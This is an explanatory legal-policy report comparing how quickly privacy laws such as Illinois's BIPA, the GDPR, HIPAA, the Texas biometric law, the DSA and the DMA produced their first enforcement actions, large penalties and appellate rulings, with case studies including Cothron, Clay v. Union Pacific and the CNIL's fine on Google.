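*Cothron v. White Castle* concerned when the limitation period begins. Latrina Cothron, a White Castle employee, did not sue until December 2018. The company argued that her claim arose with her first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008, which would have made her suit years late. Because no one sued in the law's early years, that reading would have barred many of the oldest claims. The court held by four votes to three that a claim arises with every scan, so Cothron's claims over recent scans were still in time. The dissenters thought that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, at the first scan, and that the majority's reading would lead to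 absurd penalties.

The ruling kept old claims alive, but it also suggested that an employer might owe $1,000 or more for each scan. Take an employee who scans a finger four times a day, when arriving, leaving for lunch, returning and going home. Over 250 working days that makes 1,000 scans. The table shows the most that the employer could owe for collecting the fingerprint without consent:

| Workforce and period | Scans | Per scan, negligent | Per scan, reckless | Per person, negligent | Per person, reckless |
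|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee, one year | 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| One employee, five years | 5,000 | $5 million | $25 million | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 employees, one year | 100,000 | $100 million | $500 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |

When damages are counted per scan, they depend mainly on how often people clock in, which has little to do with how much privacy they lose. Reginald Clay, a truck driver who sued Union Pacific, alleged about 1,500 scans, which the law firm Duane Morris estimates would come to $7.5 million for him alone. White Castle estimated its potential damages at more than $17 billion, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA’s 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

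The majority in *Cothron* described damages as discretionary, so courts did not have to award such sums. It found no sign that lawmakers had wanted to destroy businesses, and invited the legislature to make its intentions clear. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees.

In June 2023 the trial judge also threw out the $228 million judgment against BNSF because damages under the law are discretionary. He had calculated that sum by multiplying the jury's count of violations by $5,000, and he ordered a new trial on the amount alone. BNSF then settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver before fees, a third of what the original judgment would have given them.

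### Can a total be unconstitutionally large?

Companies have also argued that ruinous total damages breach the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits how severely a state can punish. The test for penalties fixed by statute comes from a 1919 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a $75 award to a rail passenger whom the railway had overcharged by 66 cents. The court said that such a penalty is invalid only if it is wholly disproportionate to the offence and obviously unreasonable. By that standard, $1,000 for taking a fingerprint without consent is probably constitutional.

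The stronger argument is that thousands of such penalties can add up to an unconstitutional total even if each one is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit accepted this in 2022, in a case about an award of $925 million against a company, or $500 for each of about 1.85 million unlawful marketing calls. It sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider.

BIPA defendants have mostly used this argument as a bargaining point. BNSF settled before an appeals court could consider it. In *Patel*, Facebook argued instead that a class action was unsuitable because the award could be enormous. Judge Ikuta replied that nothing in BIPA's text or history showed that the legislature would have objected to a large total. A company with a good constitutional argument still has to lose at trial before it can test that argument on appeal, and few boards want to take that risk.

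### The 2024 amendment

The legislature accepted the invitation by passing an amendment in May 2024, which the governor signed that August. If a company collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method more than once, it commits "a single violation", and the person can obtain "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as written consent.

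The law firm Smith Gambrell Russell (2026) reads the cap as one recovery per person for each type of violation and each method of collection. On that reading, an employer that negligently takes a worker's fingerprint without consent and also sends it to a payroll company without consent could owe that worker $2,000. The cap did not change the duties under the law.

The legislature did not say whether the cap applied to cases already in court, which included some of the largest. Three federal trial judges in Illinois eventually decided that it did not. One of them, in *Gregg v. Central Transport*, had first decided that it did. That put the employee's claim below the $75,000 that federal courts require for this kind of case, so the judge could no longer hear it. The employee asked for reconsideration, and the judge reversed the decision four months later. In another of the cases, the judge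 allowed an early appeal because the answer could affect whether the defendants stayed in business (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*).

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit reversed all three in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Illinois law applies procedural changes to pending cases, but not substantive ones, and Illinois courts treat a change to remedies as procedural. Chief Judge Michael Brennan found that the amendment was about remedies because the legislature had placed it in Section 20, on damages, and left Section 15, on companies' duties, unchanged. The legislature had also written about limiting a person's "recovery".

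The plaintiffs replied that *Cothron* had made every scan a violation, so the amendment took away rights they already had by turning thousands of violations into one. Brennan answered that *Cothron* had decided only when a claim arises for the time limit, not how to count violations when calculating damages. The plaintiffs' point has some merit, since the amendment redefines what counts as a violation. But under *Cothron*, judges already did not have to award the full amount, so the plaintiffs never had a firm right to payment for every scan.

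This time the workers invoked due process, arguing that shrinking their claims after they had sued was unconstitutional. The court held that plaintiffs in Illinois have no guaranteed right to a particular remedy.

*Clay* doesn't bind Illinois's own courts, since it is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appeals court had yet ruled on the question. Plaintiffs with older claims therefore have a reason to prefer state court. As *Gregg* showed, the cap may also lead them there, because a single worker's claim is now too small for federal court unless it is part of a large class action.

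In 2026 the cap was worth much more to Union Pacific than any of its other defences. The company failed to persuade judges that its scans were not fingerprints or that its Metra contracts protected it. But if Judge Hunt's class of 22,000 drivers wins, and each driver has one claim, the cap limits the total to $22 million for negligence or $110 million for recklessness. If each scan had counted as a separate claim, just 50 scans per driver would have brought the negligence total to $1.1 billion.

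Lawyers disagree about how the cap will affect trials. Charfoos and colleagues expect cheaper settlements but think more cases might also reach trial, now that losing is less dangerous. The trial formula set out earlier suggests fewer trials, since a smaller sum at stake makes a trial harder to justify. But the formula leaves out the fear of bankruptcy, which leads companies to pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of losing. The cap mostly removes that fear.

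### Who gained from the suits?

Chamber of Progress, an industry group for technology companies, argues in a study that BIPA has mainly enriched law firms. In *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of per-scan damages to inflate their settlement demands. Both speak for the companies that BIPA plaintiffs sue, but the complaint about demands is plausible, because a company facing a possible $17 billion judgment will pay something to settle even a weak case.

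The evidence on who received the money is more mixed. One firm's fee will always be far larger than one class member's payment, so the lawyers' share of the fund is a fairer measure. In the Facebook case the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15%, and most of the rest went to the people who filed claims. The 78% of the class who didn't file received nothing. The settlements with White Castle and BNSF came to roughly $1,000 and $1,600 per worker before fees, which is close to what the amended law would allow for one negligent violation. If those two cases are typical, the per-scan theory raised companies' potential liability far more than their actual payments. Some companies paid in other ways. The face-search company Clearview AI, for example, gave its class a stake in the business.

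Supporters of the suits see them as the only enforcement BIPA has had. The law had been in force for years before 2015 without a reported ruling, which supports their view. A lawyer who had worked on a brief supporting the Rosenbachs called the 2019 ruling "a clear win for consumer privacy" on a blog linked to the consumer group Public Citizen. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

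Private lawsuits finally brought BIPA into use, but they also made it hard to control. An agency can decide to ask for less than the maximum, as the FTC did in its first COPPA cases, but nobody coordinates thousands of private plaintiffs. It took a split Illinois Supreme Court decision, an amendment and a federal appeal to settle, even provisionally, how much one worker can claim over a fingerprint. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts think *Clay* will lower settlement values. Charfoos and colleagues expect fewer suits, because lawyers who are paid only if they win will have to choose cases more carefully.

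## What did Europe's first data protection fines test?

Regulators began enforcing the GDPR much sooner than plaintiffs began suing under BIPA. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, and Portugal's data protection authority decided on its first fine 53 days later, on 17 July. The FTC took longer to bring its first charge under COPPA.

Portugal fined a hospital and Germany fined a chat service, and in both cases it was fairly clear what the law required. A French case against Google, which began the day the GDPR took effect, raised the harder question of which country's authority should act when a company operates in every member state.

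### A hospital and a chat service

Barreiro Montijo, a public hospital near Lisbon, had 985 users registered as doctors but employed only 296 doctors. Doctors of any speciality could open any patient's file, and at least nine social workers also had clinical access, according to datenschutz notizen (2018), a German privacy blog. Portugal's data protection authority, the CNPD, learned of the problem from the Portuguese Doctors' Association, according to Bairrão's *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal*, or from a newspaper report, according to Privacy World, a law firm's blog. Both may be right, since *GDPR Case Study*, a student paper by Sharma, describes a newspaper article in which a doctors' union raised the issue.

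The CNPD fined the hospital €400,000 in total: €150,000 for giving staff more data than they needed, €150,000 for failing to keep the files confidential and €100,000 for weak security. The maximum fines were €20 million for each of the first two breaches and €10 million for the third. Privacy World attributes the security fine to the sensitivity of health records and the large number of patients. The CNPD did not publish its decision at the time, and the fine became public only in October, when the hospital said it would contest it. Oberschelp de Meneses, a Portuguese lawyer, noted that half of any fine went to the CNPD's own budget.

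The hospital argued that it had merely used the software the health ministry supplied to public hospitals. The CNPD replied that the hospital had to check for itself that the system complied. The hospital's more awkward objection was that the CNPD had no power to fine it. Portugal had not yet passed a law to implement the GDPR, so nobody had formally designated the CNPD as its supervisory authority. Bairrão also thought it an open question whether the fines applied to public hospitals at all.

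Parliament answered part of this in *Lei n.º 58/2019* (2019), which confirmed the CNPD's powers under the GDPR. Sharma reports that the hospital never had to pay, because the new law exempted public bodies from fines for up to three years. This account is secondhand, so it remains uncertain whether the hospital paid.

Portugal's first fine was a poor guide to its later practice. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Portugal* (2026), the CNPD must now warn an organisation before opening a penalty case, unless the breach was deliberate. This works much like a cure period, so a hospital with the same problem today might receive only a warning. The CNPD imposed 90 fines in 2023 but only two in 2025, totalling €47,000.

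The German case concerned Knuddels, one of the country's oldest chat platforms. Knuddels began encrypting passwords in 2012 but kept the old, unencrypted copies on a backup server with an outdated operating system, according to Vistra's *Important lessons from Germany's first GDPR-related fine*. In July 2018 hackers broke in, and in September the email addresses and passwords of about 330,000 users appeared online. Knuddels reported the breach to the authority on 8 September, according to Tripwire's *German Social Media Provider Fined €20K for Data Breach*. It also told its users, deleted the unencrypted passwords and improved its security.

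That November the data protection authority of the state of Baden-Württemberg fined it €20,000, or about six cents per exposed account. In the headline of its press release, the authority attributed the light penalty to the company's cooperation (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2018). Stefan Brink, who ran the authority, said regulators were "not interested in entering into a competition for the highest possible fines".

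The GDPR requires authorities to consider how far a company cooperated, what it did to limit the damage and whether it reported the breach itself. All of these counted in Knuddels's favour. Leniency also makes practical sense, because fewer companies will report breaches if authorities punish them harshly for doing so. The hospital, which had not reported itself and blamed the ministry, received a fine twenty times as large. But it had also exposed medical records, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from its attitude.

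### Google's eight months

On 25 May 2018 None of Your Business (noyb), an Austrian non-profit, complained about Google to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. It objected that people had to accept Google's privacy policy and terms before they could use an Android phone. Three days later the French group La Quadrature du Net complained that Google had no legal basis for analysing people's behaviour to target advertising. The GDPR lets non-profits complain on behalf of individuals, and the two groups represented 9,974 people.

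The dates below come from the CNIL's *Délibération n°SAN-2019-001 du 21 janvier 2019* (2019), the decision that imposed the fine.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2018 | The CNIL sends both complaints to the other EU authorities, to find out whether one of them should lead |
| 27 August | The Irish authority states in the *Irish Times* that it is not Google's lead authority |
| 21 September | The CNIL carries out an online inspection |
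| 22 October | A CNIL commissioner sends Google a report proposing a €50 million fine |
| 22 November to 4 January 2019 | Google replies in writing twice |
| 15 January | The CNIL's sanctions committee hears Google |
| 21 January | The committee imposes the €50 million fine |

CNIL staff carried out the inspection by following the steps a new user takes to set up an Android phone and create a Google account. Like the FTC staff who browsed children's websites, they could do this from a desk, and most of the evidence was Google's own documents. Google objected that only 7% of its users went through this process, since most people sign in with an existing account. The CNIL replied that 7% was still many people, and that the others relied on the same privacy documents.

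The CNIL found that Google had scattered basic information across several documents. A user needed five steps to find out how Google personalised advertising and six to find out how it tracked location. Google also asked people to accept all its uses of their data at once. Anyone who wanted to choose had to click "more options", where the box for personalised advertising was already ticked. The CNIL concluded that Google had failed to inform its users properly and had no valid consent for personalised ads.

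### Was Ireland in charge?

Google's main argument was that the CNIL should not have decided the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that handles data across borders answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country where it has its "main establishment". Google said its main establishment was in Ireland. Google Ireland had been its European headquarters since 2003, employed more than 3,600 people, signed the advertising contracts with EU customers and had a team for privacy requests.

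The GDPR defines a main establishment as the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data and can have those decisions carried out. On 19 June 2020 the Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, held that Google had neither. Google LLC, the American company, developed and ran Android by itself. Nothing showed that Google Ireland had any say over the data processing in dispute, or that it managed Google's other European subsidiaries, which might have made it a central administration.

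Other facts supported the same conclusion. Google's privacy policy of 25 May 2018 did not name Google Ireland as the decision-maker, and Google Ireland had not appointed a data protection officer. The Irish authority had publicly denied that it was in charge. In December 2018 Google told that authority that it would finish transferring responsibility for some European data to Google Ireland by 31 January 2019, which implied that the transfer was not yet complete. Google's updated privacy policy took effect on 22 January, the day after the fine. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the CNIL had apparently used the months before the reorganisation to step in.

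Because Google had no main establishment in the EU, it had no lead authority, and every national authority could act within its own territory. The court rejected Google's complaint that this broke the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence. Google also argued that the CNIL should have taken the jurisdiction question to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, but there was no disagreement between authorities for the Board to settle.

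The judgment made it fairly clear that a company wanting the Irish authority as its regulator has to give an Irish subsidiary real power to decide what data the group collects and what it does with them, and to make the other offices comply. A headquarters with many staff and a large budget is not enough. Orrick's *Highest Administrative Court in France Upholds Google's €50 Million Fine* (2020) advised that a company's choice of authority has to match where it really makes its decisions. Schrems, in noyb's *€50 million fine for Google confirmed by French Court* (2020), was pleased that companies "cannot simply declare themselves to be 'Irish'". Naming the Irish subsidiary in the privacy policy and appointing a data protection officer there would also help.

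The French court's wording seemed to leave an easier option, in which a European head office managed the other subsidiaries while decisions about data were made in the United States. The Board ruled this out in 2024 by adopting the stricter reading, under which a central administration counts only if it makes the decisions about data itself.

The court also looked at how Google was organised on the date of the fine, not the date of the complaints. In 2019 the Board accepted that a case can move to a new lead authority at any time before a final decision. If Google had finished its reorganisation a few weeks earlier, its jurisdiction argument would have been much stronger.

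Even a successful reorganisation protects a company only from fines under the GDPR. In December 2020 the CNIL fined Google LLC €60 million and Google Ireland €40 million over advertising cookies. Cookies fall under a separate EU directive that has no one-stop shop, so Google Ireland's expanded role made no difference. Conseil d'État (2022), the same court under its French name, upheld both fines.

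### Consent, the amount and the EU court

On consent, Google argued that it always asked users to agree before they finished creating an account, and that the GDPR required more explicit consent only for sensitive data, such as health records. It added that its screens followed the CNIL's 2013 advice on cookies.

The court answered that the GDPR defines consent in the same way for all kinds of data. The 2013 advice was based on an older directive that no longer applied. Google had mentioned personalised advertising only in general terms, among many other purposes, so users could not have known what they were agreeing to. A box that Google had ticked in advance did not show that the user had done anything. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled the same way on pre-ticked boxes in October 2019, nine months after the CNIL's fine, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49. That ruling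 made the fine easier to defend.

The law firm Fieldfisher (2020) pointed out that the court did not object to giving people a short notice first and the details later. But the court gave little guidance on how much the first notice must contain, and held that the CNIL had no duty to tell Google how to comply. Companies could learn from the judgment that Google's screens were unlawful, but not how much detail would have made them lawful.

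Google also argued that the fine was disproportionate and that the CNIL had not explained how it set the amount. Google's worldwide turnover in 2017 was about €96 billion, so the maximum fine was roughly €3.8 billion, and €50 million was about four and a half hours of revenue. The CNIL had justified the amount by citing the importance of the rules Google had broken, its continuing violations, and the millions of people whose data it used to sell advertising. The court accepted these reasons and held that the CNIL did not have to explain its calculation. That makes the size of a French fine hard to challenge, because a company cannot check the calculation for mistakes.

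Google had wanted a formal warning first, so that it could correct the problem before any penalty, but French law leaves that choice to the CNIL's president. The court also rejected Google's objections to the deadlines and to documents written in French. The CNIL had given Google extra time, and the court thought the company had been able to defend itself.

Finally, Google asked the judges to refer two questions to the Court of Justice before deciding. One was whether a company can have a main establishment in the EU if it makes its decisions about data elsewhere. The other was whether a single click can express consent to several purposes if the user can open a link to choose between them. The judges declined. A national court whose rulings nobody can appeal must normally refer an unclear point of EU law, so they must have considered the law clear enough. Their answers bound only France,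 whereas a Court of Justice ruling would have given every authority a definitive answer, probably a year or two later.

The CNIL must have used Google's worldwide turnover to go above the GDPR's fixed limit of €20 million, because Google's French subsidiary had a turnover of about €325 million, and 4% of that is only €13 million. Inside Privacy had expected a legal battle of three to five years over whose turnover should set the maximum fine, but the judgment came 17 months after the fine and did not discuss the point. Gibson Dunn's *GDPR Update* (2020) confirmed that Google had no further appeal in France. Courts elsewhere have since cut or annulled some GDPR fines, but Google's survived in full. It was the largest GDPR fine at the time and now ranks 20th of 3,072 on Enforcement Tracker's list (*Google LLC*).

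### The slower route through Dublin

Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Twitter, unlike Google, each had an Irish company that made the decisions about European users' data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore led on complaints about them from anywhere in the EU.

A lead authority cannot decide such a case alone. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the Board has to settle the matter. The Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that, it can decide by a simple majority. The Board's decision binds the lead authority, which then issues the final decision. In the Google case, the CNIL did not follow this procedure because there was no lead authority.

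Twitter was the first large technology company to go through the whole procedure. A bug in its Android app had made some users' private tweets public. Companies must report a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and Twitter reported this one late, in January 2019. The DPC opened an inquiry that month and circulated its draft in May 2020, proposing a fine of about €135,000 to €275,000. Other authorities objected that this was too low, and the German authorities wanted at least €7 million. The Board dismissed most of the objections but told the DPC to raise the fine, and in December 2020 the DPC set it at €450,000. The process took almost two years, although the main question was only whether Twitter had reported the breach on time.

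The campaigners' other complaints took much longer. On the day it complained about Google, noyb also filed complaints accusing Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to agree in much the same way. All three complaints went to Ireland's regulator.

| Complaint of 25 May 2018 | Authority | Decision announced | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android) | France | January 2019 | 8 months | €50 million |
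| Facebook | Ireland | January 2023 | 55 months | €210 million |
| Instagram | Ireland | January 2023 | 55 months | €180 million |
| WhatsApp | Ireland | January 2023 | 55 months | €5.5 million |

In June 2020, after Google had lost its appeal, noyb criticized the Irish authority, the DPC, for taking more than 18 months just to complete a report on these complaints. The CNIL had reached the same stage in five months. The DPC had also not yet fined any private company under the GDPR.

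The comparison is a little unfair to Ireland, because the CNIL examined only one sign-up process and no regulator outside France could overrule it. The Irish cases also raised a harder legal question. Facebook had stopped relying on consent and argued that it needed people's data to perform its contract with them, since personalised ads were part of the service. The DPC accepted that a company could rely on a contract in this way. Other authorities disagreed, and in December 2022 the Board overruled the DPC. The fine on Facebook rose from a proposed maximum of €36 million to €210 million.

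The disagreement between the authorities explains only part of the delay. The DPC circulated its draft on Facebook in October 2021, more than three years after the complaint, and no other authority could object until then. The dispute took about 14 more months. It also led to much tougher results than the DPC had proposed, as it had with Twitter, so a company with its headquarters in Ireland gained time but did not necessarily get a smaller fine.

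The EU has now set deadlines for the early stage, where most of the time went. Regulation 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025, normally gives a lead authority 15 months to finish an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The limit is 12 months for simpler cases that the authorities agree to handle through a lighter procedure. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and requires the lead authority to share a summary of the main issues with its counterparts early on, so that disagreements emerge before it writes a draft. It applies from April 2027. Even with the full extension, the limit is 27 months, compared with the 40 months that passed before the other authorities saw a draft on Facebook.

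## How long do first cases take, and what sets the pace?

The first case under the GDPR came two months after the law took effect. COPPA's came after three months and BIPA's after 78. Six more laws widen this range. The four American ones are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical records; CAN-SPAM, the federal law on unwanted email; Texas's biometric law; and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The two European ones are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest technology companies can treat rivals and customers.

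### Nine laws side by side

A "large" penalty in this table is roughly $1 million or more, including settlements. The last column includes only appeal-court rulings in enforcement cases. The numbers in brackets are months since the law took effect, except in the last column, where they are months since the first action.

| Law | Effective date | First action | First large penalty | First binding ruling |
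|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | April 2000 | July 2000 (3) | September 2006, Xanga, $1 million (77) | None; the early cases all settled |
| Texas biometric law | September 2001 | February 2022 (245) | July 2024, Meta, $1.4 billion (274) | None; Meta and Google settled |
| HIPAA privacy rule | April 2003 | August 2004, a hospital worker (16); July 2008, a health care provider (63) | January 2009, CVS, $2.25 million (69) | January 2021 (197) |
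| CAN-SPAM | January 2004 | March 2004 (2) | March 2006, Jumpstart, $900,000 (26) | November 2006 (32) |
| BIPA | October 2008 | April 2015 (78) | December 2016, L.A. Tan, $1.5 million (98) | January 2019 (45) |
| GDPR | May 2018 | July 2018 (2) | January 2019, Google, €50 million (8) | June 2020 (23) |
| CCPA | January 2020 | August 2022 (31) | The same case, Sephora, $1.2 million (31) | None; Sephora settled |
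| DSA | August 2023 for the largest platforms | July 2024 (11) | December 2025, X, €120 million (28) | None known on a fine |
| DMA | March 2024 for the first gatekeepers | June 2024 (3) | April 2025, Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million (13) | None known on a fine |

Some of these entries depend on what counts as a first action. For the two European acts, it is the European Commission's first "preliminary findings", which are its formal charges, although the Commission had opened proceedings some months earlier. The CCPA row gives the state's first case because Californians can also sue over data breaches, and some did so within months of the effective date. The dates for CAN-SPAM, the CCPA, the DMA, the DSA's early steps and the CVS settlement are the commonly reported ones, so readers who need the exact month should check official records.

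### Five years of HIPAA without a payment

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, and the health department, HHS, began enforcing its privacy rule on 14 April 2003. *Enforcement of the HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules* (Stevens, 2008) describes weak penalties. HHS could fine an organisation $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for breaches of the same requirement. It could not fine an organisation that had a reasonable excuse and fixed the problem within 30 days, in effect a cure period.

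*Medical privacy law nets no fines*, a 2006 article in the Lawrence Journal-World, reported that HHS had received 19,420 complaints in three years and had imposed no civil fines. It had closed about 73% of the complaints after finding no violation or accepting a promise to fix the problem. Winston Wilkinson, who ran the HHS office that handled them, said that it first sought voluntary compliance on any complaint and that this had worked well. Hospitals and insurers liked the policy, but Janlori Goldman, a health privacy expert at Columbia University, thought the country was "dangerously close to having a law that is essentially meaningless".

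HHS also lacked a complete procedure for most of this time, because its final rule on investigations, penalties and appeals didn't take effect until March 2006. That can't fully explain the delay, though, since two more years passed before anyone paid.

On 16 July 2008 HHS reached its first formal settlement under the privacy and security rules, with Providence Health & Services in Seattle. Thieves had taken unencrypted backup tapes, disks and laptops that staff left unattended, with records on more than 386,000 patients. Providence paid $100,000 and agreed to three years of monitoring. HHS learned of the losses from Providence and from over 30 complaints by patients, whom Providence had notified as state laws required.

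The first civil fine followed in February 2011, nearly eight years after enforcement began. HHS's *Cignet Health Fined a $4.3M Civil Money Penalty* reports that Cignet, a Maryland clinic operator, refused to give 41 patients their medical records, then ignored HHS's demands and a subpoena until a court ruled against it. Of the fine, $1.3 million was for withholding the records and $3 million was for refusing to cooperate. Organisations could nearly always avoid a fine by answering HHS's letters, so the first fine went to one that refused to.

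Congress had also raised the penalties HHS could impose in 2009, and Hogan Lovells' *HHS Imposes a $4.3 Million Civil Monetary Penalty* notes that lawmakers made clear they expected the agency to use its new powers. Under the old limits, Cignet's refusals to hand over records across three calendar years would have brought a fine of at most about $75,000, hardly enough to pay for the investigation.

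### Texas and its unused law

Texas had a biometric law seven years before Illinois did. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect on 1 September 2001. The law can look newer than it is because the current text in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* is dated April 2009, when lawmakers moved it to a new chapter. Even counting from 2009, the first case took 154 months.

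Lawmakers knew they were acting before biometrics were widely used. The Senate Research Center's *H.B. 678 77(R) Bill Analysis* (2001) called it "foreseeable" that transactions then using a password would one day use biometrics. But the price of a fingerprint system had already fallen from $2,000 to under $300 per workstation in a few years, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Protecting Biometrics Identifiers*, written when the law was new.

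Nobody used the law until 14 February 2022, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta over Tag Suggestions, the Facebook feature at issue in the Illinois class action. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth noted that this was the office's first suit under the law and that Meta had already retired the feature. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook’s parent company* (2022) reported that Paxton filed the suit on the first day of early voting in a primary election. He announced it in a town that one of his main challengers represented, and said that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

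Meta settled on 30 July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years (The Texas Tribune, 2024). That is less than 1% of the sum Texas Attorney General Paxton had mentioned, but more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. Paxton called it the largest settlement any single state had ever obtained.

Google was next to settle. Paxton had also sued it in 2022, and Bracewell (2025) reports that it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to resolve that biometric case together with claims about location tracking and private browsing. Biometric Update's *Google can depose Texas in biometric data privacy lawsuit* reports that the appeal ruling in the biometric case concerned whom Google could question under oath. No appeal court had said what the Texas law requires after 25 years and more than $2.7 billion in settlements.

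### The two years before X's fine

The Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, as a very large online platform in April 2023, and the DSA's strictest duties applied to it four months later. The Commission opened proceedings that December and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It found three breaches. X sold the blue checkmark, once a sign that an account was genuine, to anyone who paid. Its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable. X also kept researchers from using public data that it had to make available.

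These were among the easier charges to prove, since anyone can buy a checkmark or search an advertising archive. Even so, they took two years. The Commission left for later the part of its case about how X handles illegal content, where the duties are vaguer and the free speech dispute is sharper. AP reported that the fine risked renewing tension with Washington (*EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, 2025). That risk would have given the Commission a reason to be careful, but there is no direct evidence that politics slowed it down.

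After the decision, X still had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

### Who can sue, and what they know

Illinois and Texas are the closest thing in the table to a controlled comparison. Their laws cover the same identifiers and require notice and consent, and the largest early case in each state was against Facebook over the same feature. But in Illinois anyone affected can sue, while in Texas only the attorney general can enforce the law (Texas Attorney General, *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*). Illinois residents sued Facebook almost seven years before Texas did.

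Texas sued a year after a judge approved Facebook's $650 million settlement in Illinois. The private plaintiffs there had shown that the claim was worth money and that Facebook would pay to avoid a trial, so Texas ran much less risk. If that is why Attorney General Ken Paxton sued, Texas would have taken even longer without the Illinois cases.

The comparison between Texas and Illinois is imperfect. Texas allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, against $1,000 or $5,000 in Illinois, which should have created a stronger incentive to sue. Texas also changed its enforcement habits without changing its law. *Privacy Legislation in Texas* (Huffman, Treas and Fleischaker, 2026) describes an attorney general who now uses lawsuits as a main tool of privacy enforcement. A more interested attorney general might have sued in 2012.

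A private right of action does not guarantee speed, since Illinois residents also took six and a half years to file the first suit. By contrast, CAN-SPAM lets internet providers sue, and they filed the first cases in March 2004, about two months after the law took effect and a month before the FTC's first. Providers had the spam on their own servers, it cost them money every day, and the larger ones had lawyers on staff. Illinois workers had none of these advantages. Californians who sued early under the CCPA also knew they had a claim, because companies have to tell people about data breaches. Under all three laws, the time to the first suit seems to depend on how soon someone both knew about a violation and could afford to sue.

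### Complaints, cure periods and staff

HHS received 19,420 HIPAA complaints and fined nobody, so a lack of complaints is unlikely to explain its slow enforcement. The FTC looked for COPPA violations itself and brought its first penalty cases within a year. Both agencies were enforcing their own rules against organisations that were easy to find, but their policies differed. HHS closed cases when organisations promised to improve, while the FTC wanted to make public examples of violators.

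Cure periods may also delay the first public case, though other factors can delay it more. HIPAA had a 30-day cure period, as did the CCPA when California brought its first case, and their first actions against organisations came after 63 and 31 months respectively. The laws without a cure period include the five fastest in the table, but also the two slowest, BIPA and the Texas law. A cure period makes the delay harder to interpret as well, because a company that fixes its website after a private notice has obeyed the law without appearing in the record. Some of California's 31 months may have been effective enforcement through private notices. Another six were a grace period, because the attorney general could not enforce the law before July 2020.

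Staff numbers probably affect the pace, but this is hard to test because comparable figures exist for few of these enforcers. The FTC had the equivalent of 9 to 11 people working on COPPA in 2022. Texas supplemented its staff by hiring two private law firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, for the Meta case. The best evidence that the enforcer affects the pace comes from the GDPR. Ireland took almost seven times as long as France on complaints that noyb filed on the same day, although Ireland had to follow a heavier procedure.

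The DSA and DMA are also useful to compare because the Commission enforces both, over the same few years and partly against the same companies. It took 24 months from opening proceedings to fine X under the DSA, but only 13 to fine Apple and Meta under the DMA. The Commission must try to decide DMA cases within 12 months of opening them, a target it missed by only a month, while the DSA sets no such target. The DMA also has a short list of fairly specific duties, so the deadline may explain only part of the difference. Still, a deadline is one factor that legislators can easily write into a law.

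### Spread of the technology and size of the target

Early cases seem unlikely unless a technology is already widely used. Spam was everywhere in 2004 and children's websites were common in 2000, but few Texans had ever scanned a finger to buy something in 2001. By 2011 Facebook was scanning the faces in nearly every photo Texans uploaded, yet the state did not sue until 2022. Medical records were already widespread in 2003, and HHS still took five years to settle its first case. Limited use can therefore explain why there were no cases at first in Texas and Illinois, but not the later part of the wait.

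A target's money seems to have little influence on when the first action comes. The Commission charged Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, three months after the DMA's duties began. Money matters more to whether the target then fights the case. Girls' Life and Providence had little reason to fight over $30,000 or $100,000. Google could afford to appeal a €50 million fine to France's highest administrative court, and its appeal produced a binding ruling. Meta could also afford to fight Texas but settled for $1.4 billion, perhaps because losing would have cost far more. A rich defendant is more likely to fight until there is a ruling if the sum is large enough to contest but small enough that the company could survive losing.

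### Quick cases, slow rules

How soon a law gets its first case has little to do with how soon a court ruling follows. COPPA's first action took three months, and none of its early cases led to a ruling. BIPA's took 78 months, and less than four years later the Illinois Supreme Court settled who can sue. CAN-SPAM and the GDPR were both quick to a first case, and appeal rulings followed after 32 and 23 months. HIPAA's first action came within 16 months, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did not rule on a civil penalty until 14 January 2021, when it threw out a $4.3 million fine against a Texas cancer centre.

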